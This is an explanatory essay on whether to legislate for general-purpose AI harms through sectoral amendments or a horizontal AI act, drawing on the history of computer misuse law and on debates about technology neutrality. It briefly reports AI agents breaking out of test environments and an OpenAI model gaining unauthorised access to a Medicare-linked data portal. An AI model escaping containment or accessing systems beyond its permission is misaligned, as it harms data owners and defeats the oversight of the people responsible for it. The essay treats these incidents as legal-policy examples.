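# Amending Existing Laws or Passing an AI Act: How to Legislate for Harms from General-Purpose AI Models

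## Two ways to legislate for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. When such a model causes a new kind of harm, a legislature has two main ways to respond. It can make a *sectoral amendment*, which changes the existing law of one field, such as criminal, election or copyright law. Or it can pass a *horizontal AI statute*, which regulates AI systems or models themselves in every field where people use them.

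Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a chatbot, asks for a picture of her naked, and sends the convincing forgery it produces round the office. A sectoral amendment would make it an offence under the criminal code to create or share a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent, and the police would investigate the man. A horizontal AI statute would regulate the company that trained the model. Before release, the company would have to test whether the model makes such images and build in safeguards against them. A regulator could fine the company for failing to do so, whether or not anyone ever caught the man.

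The UK has already made it a crime to use AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, a step the country's AI minister took credit for in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). British MPs doubt that this kind of law is enough by itself. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists five approaches that may all be necessary, including criminalising the misuse of models and putting a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

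### Models without a fixed purpose

Most software does the job its maker built it for. Developers train a large language model on an enormous quantity of text, often with images as well, and then train it to follow instructions in ordinary language. The user chooses the task, which the developer may never have thought of. A complete list of uses would have to include every instruction anyone might give, and it would grow each time a company connected the model to a new tool, such as a web browser or a payment system.

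The EU ran into this problem while writing its AI Act. According to a 2023 description by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the draft sorted applications of AI into four tiers of risk. It banned some (such as social scoring), put strict requirements on others (such as hiring and law enforcement), required only transparency from chatbots, and left most uses to voluntary measures. A large language model can fall into several tiers at once, because the same model can run a chatbot and rank job applicants for an employer. According to *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026), the EU proposed the Act in 2021 and had nearly finished the text when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the new general-purpose systems did not fit the categories. Legislators then added rules for the models themselves, and the Act became law in the summer of 2024.

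Some lawyers think the law should not treat general-purpose AI as a separate category. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, proposes leaving general-purpose models undefined and dividing the life of any AI system into a learning phase and a deployment phase, with most rules depending on the task it is deployed for. This works well for harms that first appear in a particular use. It looks weaker for damage a model does before it is deployed, because Park's rules for the learning phase mainly concern data mining, copyright and personal data. Such damage is no longer hypothetical. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have broken out of test environments.

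### Developer, deployer and user

At least three parties are usually involved in producing an output. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and decides what it can do and what safeguards it has. The *deployer* is the business or public body that uses the model in a product or service. The *user* gives the model its instructions. In the example, the developer might be an AI laboratory, the deployer might be a small firm that sells a photo-editing app built on the laboratory's model, and the user would be the man in the office.

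The developer, the deployer and the user know different things and can do different things. The developer can change the model for everybody at once, but it doesn't know who the woman in the photograph is. The deployer can often see the requests made through its app and can block an account. The user knows who the woman is and whether she agreed.

Real chains are more complicated than this. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both developer and deployer. In EU law, "providers" are roughly the developers and sellers of AI systems, and Park notes that importers, distributors and deployers also have their own obligations. Some developers also publish a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards, and the chain may consist of one person whom neither the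 developer nor any deployer can observe.

### Crimes, and harms without a culprit

A crime normally has two parts, and the prosecutor must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. The first is the *prohibited act*, which includes the circumstances that make the conduct wrong. For example, creating a sexual image is not an offence in itself, but it may be one if the image shows a real person who has not consented. The second is the *fault element*, the state of mind that the offence requires. This may be intention (the defendant meant to create the image), knowledge (the defendant knew that the person had not consented) or recklessness (the defendant saw the risk that the person had not consented and went ahead without good reason). Some offences require only carelessness, and some, mostly regulatory ones, require no fault.

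Both parts are fairly easy to prove against the user, since his typed request records what he wanted. They are much harder to prove against the developer. It is unclear whether the developer "created" an image that its model produced on somebody else's instruction. Its engineers may have known that the model could produce nude pictures, but that is not the same as knowing about this picture. Recklessness fits better, but a prosecutor would typically have to show that particular people in the company saw the risk and unreasonably took it. The model cannot stand trial, and criminal law does not recognise it as having a state of mind.

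If a model does something harmful that no person asked for, it may cause damage of a kind the criminal law forbids without anyone having the required fault element. This matters most for *emergent risks*, dangers from a model's abilities or behaviour that nobody foresaw when the law, or the model, was made. Forged images are no longer an emergent risk, because legislators know about them and can describe them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) gives a better example. OpenAI reported that in June 2026 one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Hacking has long been a crime, but a hacking offence that requires a person to intend the access is hard to apply when no person did.

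### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before harm occurs and *ex post* if it applies afterwards. Licences, compulsory risk assessments and checks before sale, already used for medicines and chemicals, are ex ante, while prosecutions and lawsuits are ex post. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, explains that many legislators now lean towards ex ante rules because people who sue after an injury generally have to show fault and causation, which is hard when the system is opaque and complicated.

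AI statutes are often used to prevent harm and amendments to respond to it, but a legislature can use either for both purposes. A criminal code can forbid the supply of an app designed to undress people in photographs, which lets prosecutors act against the supplier before there is a victim. An AI statute can give injured people a right to compensation. The EU planned to supplement its mainly preventive AI Act with a separate directive on liability for harm done by AI, but withdrew the proposal in early 2025.

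### Where governments stand

The literature has several names for this choice. Park lists "omnibus" versus "sectoral" and "bundled" versus "unbundled", among others, and many writers say "horizontal" versus "vertical". The Carnegie Endowment uses "vertical" for new rules about one type or application of AI, which may leave all existing statutes unchanged, while *Comparing Apples to Oranges* also uses it for existing employment, housing or transport law that regulators extend to AI.

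As of December 2026, the EU and South Korea are closest to the horizontal approach, each with a general AI act; South Korea's has been in force since January. The UK is closer to the other approach. Its regulators apply five common principles in their own fields, and it has no statute for frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposes to explore covering some AI risks through a cyber security bill. Japan passed an AI promotion act in 2025 that imposes no penalties and leaves most harms to existing law. China regulates particular kinds of AI, such as recommendation algorithms, and according to Mulrenan it dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda. The American states mix the two approaches. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws, which the American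 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, alongside older laws that also apply to AI. Australia has announced mandatory safeguards for frontier developers but has not yet legislated.

### The questions a legislature must answer

Whichever way a government leans, it has roughly the same work to do, and it saves effort by doing it in this order.

1. Does existing law already cover the harm? An offence written for photographs may or may not reach an image that no camera took. If it does, there may be nothing to draft.
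2. How closely should the text follow the technology? A *technology-neutral* rule describes conduct or its effects ("creates a sexual image of another person"). A *technology-specific* rule names the means ("uses an AI model to create" one).
3. Whom should the law bind: the user, the deployer, the developer, or more than one of them?
4. What should the text say? An amendment has to fit the concepts of the field it enters, and criminal, election and copyright law have very different ones. An AI statute has to define which models it covers and what their developers must do.
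5. Would the draft have worked on real incidents, including those in which nobody meant any harm?
6. Who will update the law when the models change, and how quickly can they do it?
7. Where an AI statute and an older law both apply, which one prevails? In the United States this includes *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. It is a live issue: Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress, none of which would displace stronger state laws.

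### Five tests

*Coverage* is whether the law reaches the harm at all, including harms nobody foresaw. The European Commission's case for a horizontal law, as Park summarises it, rests on features AI systems share, including opacity, autonomous behaviour and unpredictability. If harms in different fields have the same causes, one statute can protect people in fields its drafters never considered. Supporters of sectoral law answer that most AI harms resemble problems those fields already had. This seems largely right for the forged image, since the woman would have been wronged in much the same way if a skilled retoucher had made the picture. It is less convincing for the Medicare breach.

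A national law's reach also largely ends at the border, and most developers of the leading models are based in the United States or China. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. But Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds has played down what a national law can do, saying it is "not as easy" as passing one and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

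*Precision* means that people can tell what the law requires of them and that the law leaves harmless conduct alone. Criminal law has to be especially precise, because people should be able to know in advance what they can go to prison for. Precision is hard to achieve in horizontal statutes. The Carnegie Endowment argues that no purely horizontal law can set meaningfully specific requirements for every application, which is why the EU leaves much of the detail to technical standards bodies, where industry has historically had the strongest voice. But laws on narrow subjects can also be vague. China's regulation on recommendation algorithms, which covers a single technology, requires companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy".

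*Speed* covers both the first enactment and later changes. The EU took about three years to turn its proposal into law. Canada's horizontal bill, introduced in 2022, stalled. Executive action is faster but easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 order made developers of the most powerful models report to the government without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A short amendment to a criminal code can also pass quickly, but a legislature that relies on amendments will need another one for each new harm.

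*Provability* is whether a prosecutor, regulator or injured person could establish the required facts with evidence they can get. Breach of a duty to run safety tests is relatively easy to prove, because an inspector can ask for the results. An offence that depends on what a developer's staff foresaw is hard to prove, and much of the evidence will be on the developer's computers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, relies on voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this does not guarantee that incidents will be disclosed or that the institute will get access to new models before release.

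*Timing* is whether the law applies before or after the harm. There is a strong case for acting early where the damage is permanent, since a conviction does not remove a forged image from the phones it has reached, and a developer cannot recall model weights once they are published. But early rules are limited because developers can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A law could impose a duty broad enough to make them search for unidentified dangers too, but a duty that broad is difficult to write precisely.

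## Checking whether existing law covers the harm: the computer misuse precedent

The standard way to find out whether a harm is already illegal is to take the nearest existing offence, list its elements (the facts a prosecutor must prove) and compare each one with what happened. If even one element is missing, the defendant would be acquitted, so drafters then try similar offences. If none of those fits either, the law has a gap.

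Computer hacking is a useful case to practise on. Legislators faced it in the 1980s as a new harm done with a new technology, and readers can now judge their choices by forty years of court cases.

### The Prestel hackers

Prestel was a British Telecom information service. Customers dialled in from a home computer, typed a ten-digit identification number and a password, and read the pages on a television screen. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen repeatedly logged in with other customers' numbers and passwords. The House of Lords' final judgment in their case, *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), records that they read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and caused other people's accounts to be charged, mainly to show off their skill.

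Britain had no offence of hacking, so prosecutors charged the two men with forgery under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. The charge was plausible because the Act was only three years old when the hacking began, and its drafters had considered computers. A forged "instrument" could be a disc or a tape as well as a piece of paper, and the Act covered forgeries used on machines as well as on people.

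| What the prosecutor had to prove | What happened | Did it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defendant made an instrument, such as a disc, a tape or another device on which information is "recorded or stored" | The computer held the number and password for a moment while it checked them, then wiped them | No |
| The instrument was false, for example because it claimed an authority it did not have | The men used other customers' details without permission | The Lords did not need to decide |
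| The defendant intended a person or machine to accept it as genuine | They wanted the computer to let them in, but the part of it they were supposed to have fooled was also the supposed instrument | Doubtful |
| Accepting it would lead to an act that harmed somebody's interests | The Act treated a machine's response to a false instrument as harmful in this sense | Yes, if the rest did |

The prosecution argued that the instrument was the small area of the computer's memory that held the number and password during the check. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed. In ordinary English, to record or store something is to keep it for an appreciable time so that somebody can retrieve it later. The computer held the number and password too briefly to meet that definition, so the men had not made an instrument and had not committed forgery.

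Apparently nobody had checked the elements of the offence beforehand. The prosecution had not said what the false instrument was supposed to be, and the defence had not asked. The trial judge raised the question at the close of the prosecution's case, then left it to the jury, which convicted both men in April 1986. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in July 1987, and the Lords upheld that decision in April 1988. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Lane called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to make the facts fit an Act designed for something else. He said that getting into a data bank by a trick was not a crime, and that it was for the legislature to make it one.

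Related offences were not much help. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, a Home Office minister confirmed that stealing information was not in itself a crime. Deception offences generally applied only if a human being was deceived, and a peer asked the government whether it would [extend them to machines] (Hansard, 1989).

### Where old law did stretch

Charges of criminal damage worked better, at least against people who changed or deleted data. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 protects only tangible property, and a computer program is not tangible. In Cox v Riley (1986), a man erased the programs from a plastic circuit card that controlled his employer's computerised saw. The Divisional Court upheld his conviction because the card itself was tangible and restoring it would take time, labour and money.

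The Court of Appeal went further in R v Whiteley (1991). Nicholas Whiteley had broken into a network linking British universities, where he deleted and added files. He argued that he had affected only information and had left the disks undamaged. The court held that although the property had to be tangible, the damage itself did not have to be. It found that Whiteley had damaged the disks by rearranging their magnetic particles in a way that made them less useful to their owners.

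Stretching an old law to cover hacking sometimes worked. It succeeded when a hacker left a lasting change in a physical object, but failed in Gold and Schifreen, where the only trace vanished in an instant. Prosecutors could not be sure of this in advance. For almost fifteen months after the jury's verdict, they had some reason to think that forgery covered the misuse of a password, until the appeal court rejected that reading. A legislature that relies on a stretched offence should therefore identify the element being stretched furthest and ask what happens if an appeal court refuses to accept it. Parliament cannot fairly close the gap for past cases, since criminal law should not punish people for what was legal when they did it.

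### A narrow repair or a new offence

The obvious fix was to amend the Forgery Act. In November 1987 the MP Alex Carlile asked whether the government would change the Act's definition of an instrument to cover hacking (Hansard, 1987). The minister referred him to an earlier answer. The government was waiting for the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Commission was already examining whether the existing criminal law was adequate (Hansard, 1987).

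Forgery law was the wrong place for a rule against hacking. A short amendment covering information held for an instant would have fixed the element that failed in the House of Lords, but it would have left the odd result that the forged object and the deceived machine were the same thing. It also would not have covered a hacker who gets in through a software flaw without using anybody's password, because that person has not pretended to be anyone.

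The Scottish Law Commission described two views on computer misuse that also appear in the debate about AI. Some people saw no justification for offences that applied only to computers when the underlying difficulties arose in many other activities too. Others thought computers had become so central to daily life that people needed a clear and comprehensive statement of what the law allowed.

The Law Commission's October 1989 report, Computer Misuse, recommended new offences, but only three. The Commission wanted to criminalise unauthorised access even by people who took nothing, partly for deterrence and partly because the owner of a hacked system has to spend time and money finding out what the intruder did. It also recommended an offence of unauthorised modification, despite Cox v Riley, because police and prosecutors had said they found it hard to explain to courts how deleting data could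 damage property.

Emma Nicholson MP had already introduced a bill in April 1989, but it was widely considered flawed and ran out of time, according to a 2004 review of the law by the All Party Parliamentary Internet Group. Michael Colvin MP then took up the Commission's recommendations in another private member's bill, which became the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* on 29 June 1990, a little over two years after the Lords' ruling.

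The Act falls between a sectoral amendment and a horizontal statute. It was a separate law about one technology, and it applied wherever anyone used a computer. But it created only criminal offences, and in its original form it put no duties on the companies that made or ran computers.

### What the 1990 Act made criminal

Section 1 contains the basic offence. A person commits it by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to any program or data held in any computer, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person does not have to gain access, so typing a stolen password is enough even if the computer rejects it. The maximum sentence was originally six months in prison.

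Section 2 covered unauthorised access with intent to commit or facilitate a more serious crime, such as hacking into a bank to steal. Section 3 covered unauthorised modification of a computer's contents with intent to impair its operation or the reliability of its data, for example by planting a virus. Each offence carried up to five years in prison. Parliament also ended the approach taken in Cox v Riley and Whiteley by providing that changing a computer's contents counted as criminal damage only if it impaired the physical condition of the machine or storage medium. Whiteley's appeal came after the Act but concerned his conduct before it.

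The conduct in the Prestel case would meet every element of the section 1 offence. Gold and Schifreen made the computer perform a function by typing in the details, they intended to access its data, they had no permission, and they knew that. Under section 1, how long the computer kept the password no longer matters.

The Act does not define "computer". The Law Commission had looked at definitions and found them so complicated that they would only give lawyers more to argue about. *Computer misuse and the law*, an academic study of the basic offence, explains that Parliament left key terms undefined so that the Act would be technology-neutral and long-lasting. This has worked well for "computer", which covers smartphones and rented servers in data centres without Parliament ever having had to update it.

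"Unauthorised" has caused much more trouble. The 1990 Act makes it depend on the consent of whoever is entitled to control access. This is easy to apply to a stranger who breaks in, but *Computer misuse and the law* points out that an owner can allow somebody to use a computer while restricting which data they see, in ways the Law Commission had not envisaged. The courts had to work this out case by case. In DPP v Bignell (1997), two police officers had got details of cars from the Police National Computer for private reasons, and the Divisional Court held that this was not unauthorised access because they were allowed to use the system. The Lords rejected that reasoning two years later in Allison, holding that permission has to cover the particular data. That case concerned an American Express employee who could open any customer's account but had permission to open only those assigned to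 her.

### Repairs in 2006 and 2015

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer with so many messages that nobody else can use it. It was a poor fit for the 1990 Act, because the attacker may not need to break into the computer, and the messages may look ordinary. The problem reached the courts after a teenager, David Lennon, lost his job at an insurance firm and used a program called Avalanche to send the firm about five million emails. He was charged under section 3.

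A district judge threw the case out in November 2005. He accepted that the emails modified the server's contents, but reasoned that a company running an email server consents to receiving email, and he could not see how five million authorised messages became unauthorised. The Divisional Court reversed his decision in DPP v Lennon (2006). It held that the firm's consent had limits and plainly did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate. The court had stretched the new law to cover these emails, much as judges had earlier stretched criminal damage.

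Parliament changed the text anyway, through the Police and Justice Act 2006. Proposals to revise the Computer Misuse Act had been circulating since 2003, according to the Open Rights Group's *Computer Misuse Act reform*. The 2006 Act replaced "modification" in section 3 with any unauthorised act in relation to a computer, if the person intended to impair its operation or was reckless about doing so. Prosecutors no longer had to show that an attack changed the computer's contents. The 2006 Act also raised the maximum sentence to ten years for the section 3 offence and two years for basic unauthorised access. The changes took effect in England and Wales in October 2008.

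The 2006 Act also added section 3A, which made it an offence to make, supply or obtain tools for hacking. This was hard to draft because defenders use the same tools as attackers to find weak points in their own systems. Supplying a tool is an offence if the supplier believes that somebody is likely to use it for a computer crime, even if the supplier does not intend this. In a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the Earl of Erroll said the clause left no defence for "being a good guy". He recalled that he and others had been unhappy with it but accepted it because they needed something against freely available hacking tools.

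The Serious Crime Act 2015 added a more serious offence, section 3ZA, for unauthorised acts that cause or create a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The defendant must intend that damage or be reckless about it, and the worst cases can bring a life sentence. Prosecutors have hardly used it. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the second conviction came only in 2026. Two young men each got five and a half years for hacking Transport for London in 2024, which caused an estimated £29 million of damage and £10 million of lost income. The first conviction was of a worker at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, who had taken top-secret files home.

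There have been only two convictions in eleven years, probably because such attacks are rare and hard to investigate, though the offence could also be badly drafted. The Transport for London inquiry took nearly two years and involved police in several countries, and redefining the crime would not have made it much quicker. The police are instead asking for Cybercrime Risk Orders, civil orders that would let them restrict a suspect before there is enough evidence to prosecute. The government expects to introduce these in late 2027 or early 2028.

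### Security researchers and the missing defence

The element-by-element test can also show whether an offence covers conduct that ought to be legal. For example, a security researcher might suspect that a hospital's website is exposing patients' records, and request one page to check before she warns the hospital. She has caused a computer to perform a function, intending to access data she knows she has no permission to access, and her good motive is no defence under section 1.

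On New Year's Eve 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated through a website collecting for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. He then worried that the site was a fake and typed an address designed to test its security. In 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted him under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and fined him £400, though the judge expressed regret.

Such convictions appear to be rare, and most of the evidence is about fear of prosecution. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* cites a 2020 survey in which 80% of security professionals worried that they might be prosecuted for doing their jobs. The survey came from CyberUp, a campaign to change the law, so it may overstate the problem. The same article gives a better-documented example: police visited Simon Whittaker, a consultant in Belfast, after somebody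 wrongly linked his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack. The Open Rights Group fairly points out that the need to prove knowledge protects people who enter a closed part of a system by mistake, but this doesn't help professionals who enter it knowingly as part of their work.

The campaign for a statutory defence has been running since January 2020. Peers tabled one version in June 2022. As worded in Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022), the defence depended partly on whether the owner would have consented to the test if they had known the circumstances. Ministers have feared that criminals would use such a defence as a loophole, and Patrick Vallance gave this reason for opposing another attempt in January 2025. The government changed its position in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers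 who met certain safeguards. It put reform in its legislative programme in May 2026.

The UK's planned defence for security researchers is very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the plans, reports that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to carry out the tests personally and hold an accreditation that only about 300 people have, roughly 0.4% of the workforce. Nobody had settled whether a test run by an AI agent would count as personal, so the defence could be out of date before it passes. In response to the fear of loopholes, the industry points to Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States, which have less restrictive rules and, it says, no reported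 difficulty in prosecuting criminals.

As of late November 2026, the defence was still not in force. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government expects to introduce the bill containing the defence in 2027.

Parliament has been quicker to close gaps in computer misuse law than to narrow offences that are too broad. It passed the 1990 Act 26 months after the Lords freed Gold and Schifreen, and it rewrote section 3 about a year after the district judge freed Lennon. The researchers have been waiting for almost seven years. One reason may be that a gap in the law produces a court case that newspapers can report, while an overly broad offence mostly deters research, which is harder to see. Another is that a minister who narrows an offence risks being blamed if a criminal later escapes conviction. Whatever the reason, drafters cannot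 count on a later Parliament to narrow a broad offence as readily as it would close a gap.

### The American version

Congress legislated earlier and defined more terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 rewrote a 1984 statute and defines a computer as an electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical or other high-speed data-processing device. The definition excludes automated typewriters and handheld calculators. The Act's main offences originally covered crimes against "federal interest" computers, chiefly those used by the government and financial institutions, and crimes involving computers in more than one state.

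That limit did not last. In 1996 Congress replaced "federal interest computer" with "protected computer", which included any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, and extended the offence of obtaining information well beyond the financial and government records it had mostly covered. Congress added computers abroad in 2001, and in 2008 it dropped a requirement that the information be obtained through an interstate or foreign communication. By then the law covered practically every computer connected to the internet. None of these amendments settled what "authorization" meant, although the answer now affected far more people.

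Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, was among the first people tried under the 1986 text. In November 1988 he released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He did not want it to slow the machines down, so he had it check whether each computer already held a copy. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer always report that it did, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often computers would be checked. Copies piled up and computers across the country crashed. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites from $200 to more than $53,000.

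In United States v. Morris (1991), a federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction despite his argument that he had not intended any damage. It read "intentionally" in the statute as applying to the access and not to the harm that followed, so the prosecution had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization. This drafting choice is important for programs that behave in ways their makers did not plan, because a law can require intent only for the first step and still hold people responsible for consequences they didn't intend. Such a law would be less useful against the developer of an AI agent that breaks into a computer when nobody told it to, because Morris, unlike that developer, meant his program to get in. Congress later made the distinction between intending access and intending damage explicit, with separate offences for causing damage intentionally,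 recklessly, or without any fault as to the damage.

The Act also punishes people who have permission to use a computer but "exceed authorized access". For years American appeals courts disagreed about whether this covered an employee who used a work database for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was caught in an FBI sting after looking up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work.

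The Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three in Van Buren v. United States (2021). It held that a person exceeds authorized access by going into files or folders that are off limits to them, but not by looking at permitted files for a bad reason. The majority worried that the government's interpretation would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on an office computer against company policy. The ruling came 35 years after the 1986 Act, and the Court still left open whether a written policy can put files off limits or only a technical barrier can.

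The comparison suggests that defining the technology carefully does little to stop an offence from becoming too broad. Britain left "computer" undefined, America defined it at length, and both ended up in long disputes about permission. Drafters of an AI offence would probably do better to focus on defining whatever term separates wrongful use from ordinary use, as permission does in computer misuse law.

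Narrowing such a word causes problems too, because it can exclude harmful conduct. Van Buren had taken money to look up a private person's records, and the ruling put that conduct outside the main federal hacking law. British prosecutors still use section 1 against police officers who do the same. However, British security researchers lack a protection that their American colleagues have had since 2022, when the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. A later US attorney general could withdraw that policy without asking Congress.

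## Choosing how closely to tie the law to the technology

The 1990 Act leaves "computer" undefined, which is a small example of technology-neutral drafting. Ojanen writes in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025) that neutrality has been a guiding principle of EU technology law since the late 1990s. Few people oppose it outright, but Marco Almada, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, writes in his newsletter issue *Of contestation and magic* (2026) that people find neutrality desirable without agreeing on what it requires.

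### What people mean by neutrality

Reed (2007) pointed out that supporters of technology neutrality use the term in several senses. Sometimes they mean that the law should treat the same conduct alike online and offline, so that a threat sent by email is as criminal as one sent by post. In telecoms they usually mean that the law should not favour one technology over its competitors. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read the EU's telecoms rules this way, to mean that the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed.

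Legislators often have a third aim, which is to write a law that lasts. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, considers this the most useful version of technology neutrality for them, provided the statute is general enough to survive technological change but still specific enough to give legal certainty.

These aims can conflict. A ban on "unsolicited messages" might last for decades, but it would treat junk faxes and junk emails alike, even though only the fax uses up the recipient's paper. To treat the two fairly, the drafter may have to name each technology in the law.

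### How new technology unsettles old rules

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four kinds. The simplest arises when people start doing something that no rule covers. Railways, for example, created the need for laws about vehicles on fixed tracks.

Sometimes a rule exists but it is unclear how it applies. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. An appeals court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the couple's interests instead.

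In other cases the rule is clear but covers the wrong things. Bennett Moses imagines a park that bans vehicles to keep out noise and pollution. The ban would exclude a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but it might allow a noisy hover car that flies over the grass. An American rule of evidence that let businesses submit their original written records in court had a similar problem. Computers constantly overwrote their records, so there was often no original to submit, and many courts had to alter the rule.

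Finally, a rule can become obsolete. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant copying onto digital tape. People later copied music over the internet instead, and copyright owners received no compensation under the Act for those copies.

More careful drafting can solve only some of this. A drafter can decide whether roller skates count as vehicles, but she cannot decide this for things nobody has invented. The usual advice is to write the law around its goal rather than a particular technology, and Bennett Moses tests that advice on car brakes. A rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes favours one product. A rule that every car must stop within a certain distance on a wet road treats all existing brakes equally, but it would exclude a future car that brakes badly and protects everyone in some other way.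 A rule about avoiding harmful collisions would allow that car, but it might not cover a machine that passes through solid objects. Only the rule that "all must act so as to preserve human life" would never be outdated by an invention, but manufacturers could not work out from it what to build.

A legal duty on AI developers to "prevent harm" would have the same defect. Bennett Moses concludes that wording alone cannot make a statute neutral towards unknown technologies, and that courts, agencies and law reform bodies have to keep correcting the statute.

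### The argument that general law is enough

Several American writers think legislatures should not pass laws about AI at all. The American Enterprise Institute's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) argues that the law should punish "bad outcomes no matter the means". Killing people is already illegal, whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or an AI-powered machine. On this view, a state worried about discrimination by algorithms should simply ban discrimination.

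The article also doubts that anyone can define AI. Colorado's AI law defined it as a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", and the article challenges readers to show how this definition excludes an ordinary light switch. The example is exaggerated, because a light switch does not infer anything in the normal sense of the word. Other cases are harder, such as a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales.

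The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives examples of general law being applied to AI. American courts have punished lawyers who filed briefs citing cases made up by chatbots, using professional rules that long predate them. In 2023 Rohit Chopra, then head of the US consumer finance regulator, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Cato concedes that old rules can also hinder AI by accident. The US Department of Transportation has had to consider whether to change its existing rules to allow for driverless cars. This example complicates the case for neutrality, because a rule that never mentions a technology can still put it at a disadvantage.

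Dickinson (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future*, and sums it up as "Fraud is still fraud." He thinks legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, and that they end up fixing answers before the questions are clear. Large technology companies are well placed to shape whatever rules result. American agencies then struggle to update them, because changing a regulation has become so slow and so open to legal challenge. Dickinson would rather let judges extend general principles case by case. He accepts that legislatures must sometimes act, but wants the changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

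His argument is strongest where a victim can identify a wrongdoer and sue. Judges have less freedom in criminal law, and general wording doesn't guarantee that they will use the freedom they have. Under the common approach of treating a statute as "always speaking", described in drafting slides from CIAJ (2016), a Canadian institute for the justice system, an Act may cover something its drafters did not foresee if that thing falls within both the Act's purpose and its words, read liberally. Courts can disagree about what that allows. In 1921, according to Leenes, a Dutch professor of law and technology, the Dutch Supreme Court applied an old criminal provision protecting property to electricity. The court reasoned that people could control, transfer, store and value electricity, so it deserved the same protection as other assets. Germany's highest criminal court had decided in the 1890s that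 electricity was not a "thing" anybody could steal, and the German legislature had to create a separate offence in 1900.

General law is also less useful when nobody chose the outcome. A law against killing applies to someone who uses an AI system as a weapon just as it does to someone who uses a hammer, but an AI system, unlike a hammer, could kill without anyone directing it to.

### The argument for naming the technology

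Paul Ohm made the best-known case against technology-neutral laws in a 2010 article on surveillance law. As Ojanen summarises it, technology-specific laws are often better because legislators have to reconsider them when the technology changes. A neutral law can come to cover new technologies without another vote.

American law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials, shows how this can happen. Police can use one after certifying to a court that the information is relevant to an investigation, which is much easier than getting a warrant. In 2001 Congress extended the definition from telephone numbers to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which also covers internet traffic. Three years later the secret foreign intelligence court relied on that definition to let the National Security Agency collect data about emails in bulk, which Congress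 had not publicly debated.

The effect of technology-neutral wording therefore depends heavily on the kind of rule. In a prohibition, it protects people against new methods of harming them, but in a rule that grants a power, it can give the state new ways to watch them. A legislature could sensibly ban forged sexual images "by any means" while listing exactly which records a regulator may take from an AI developer.

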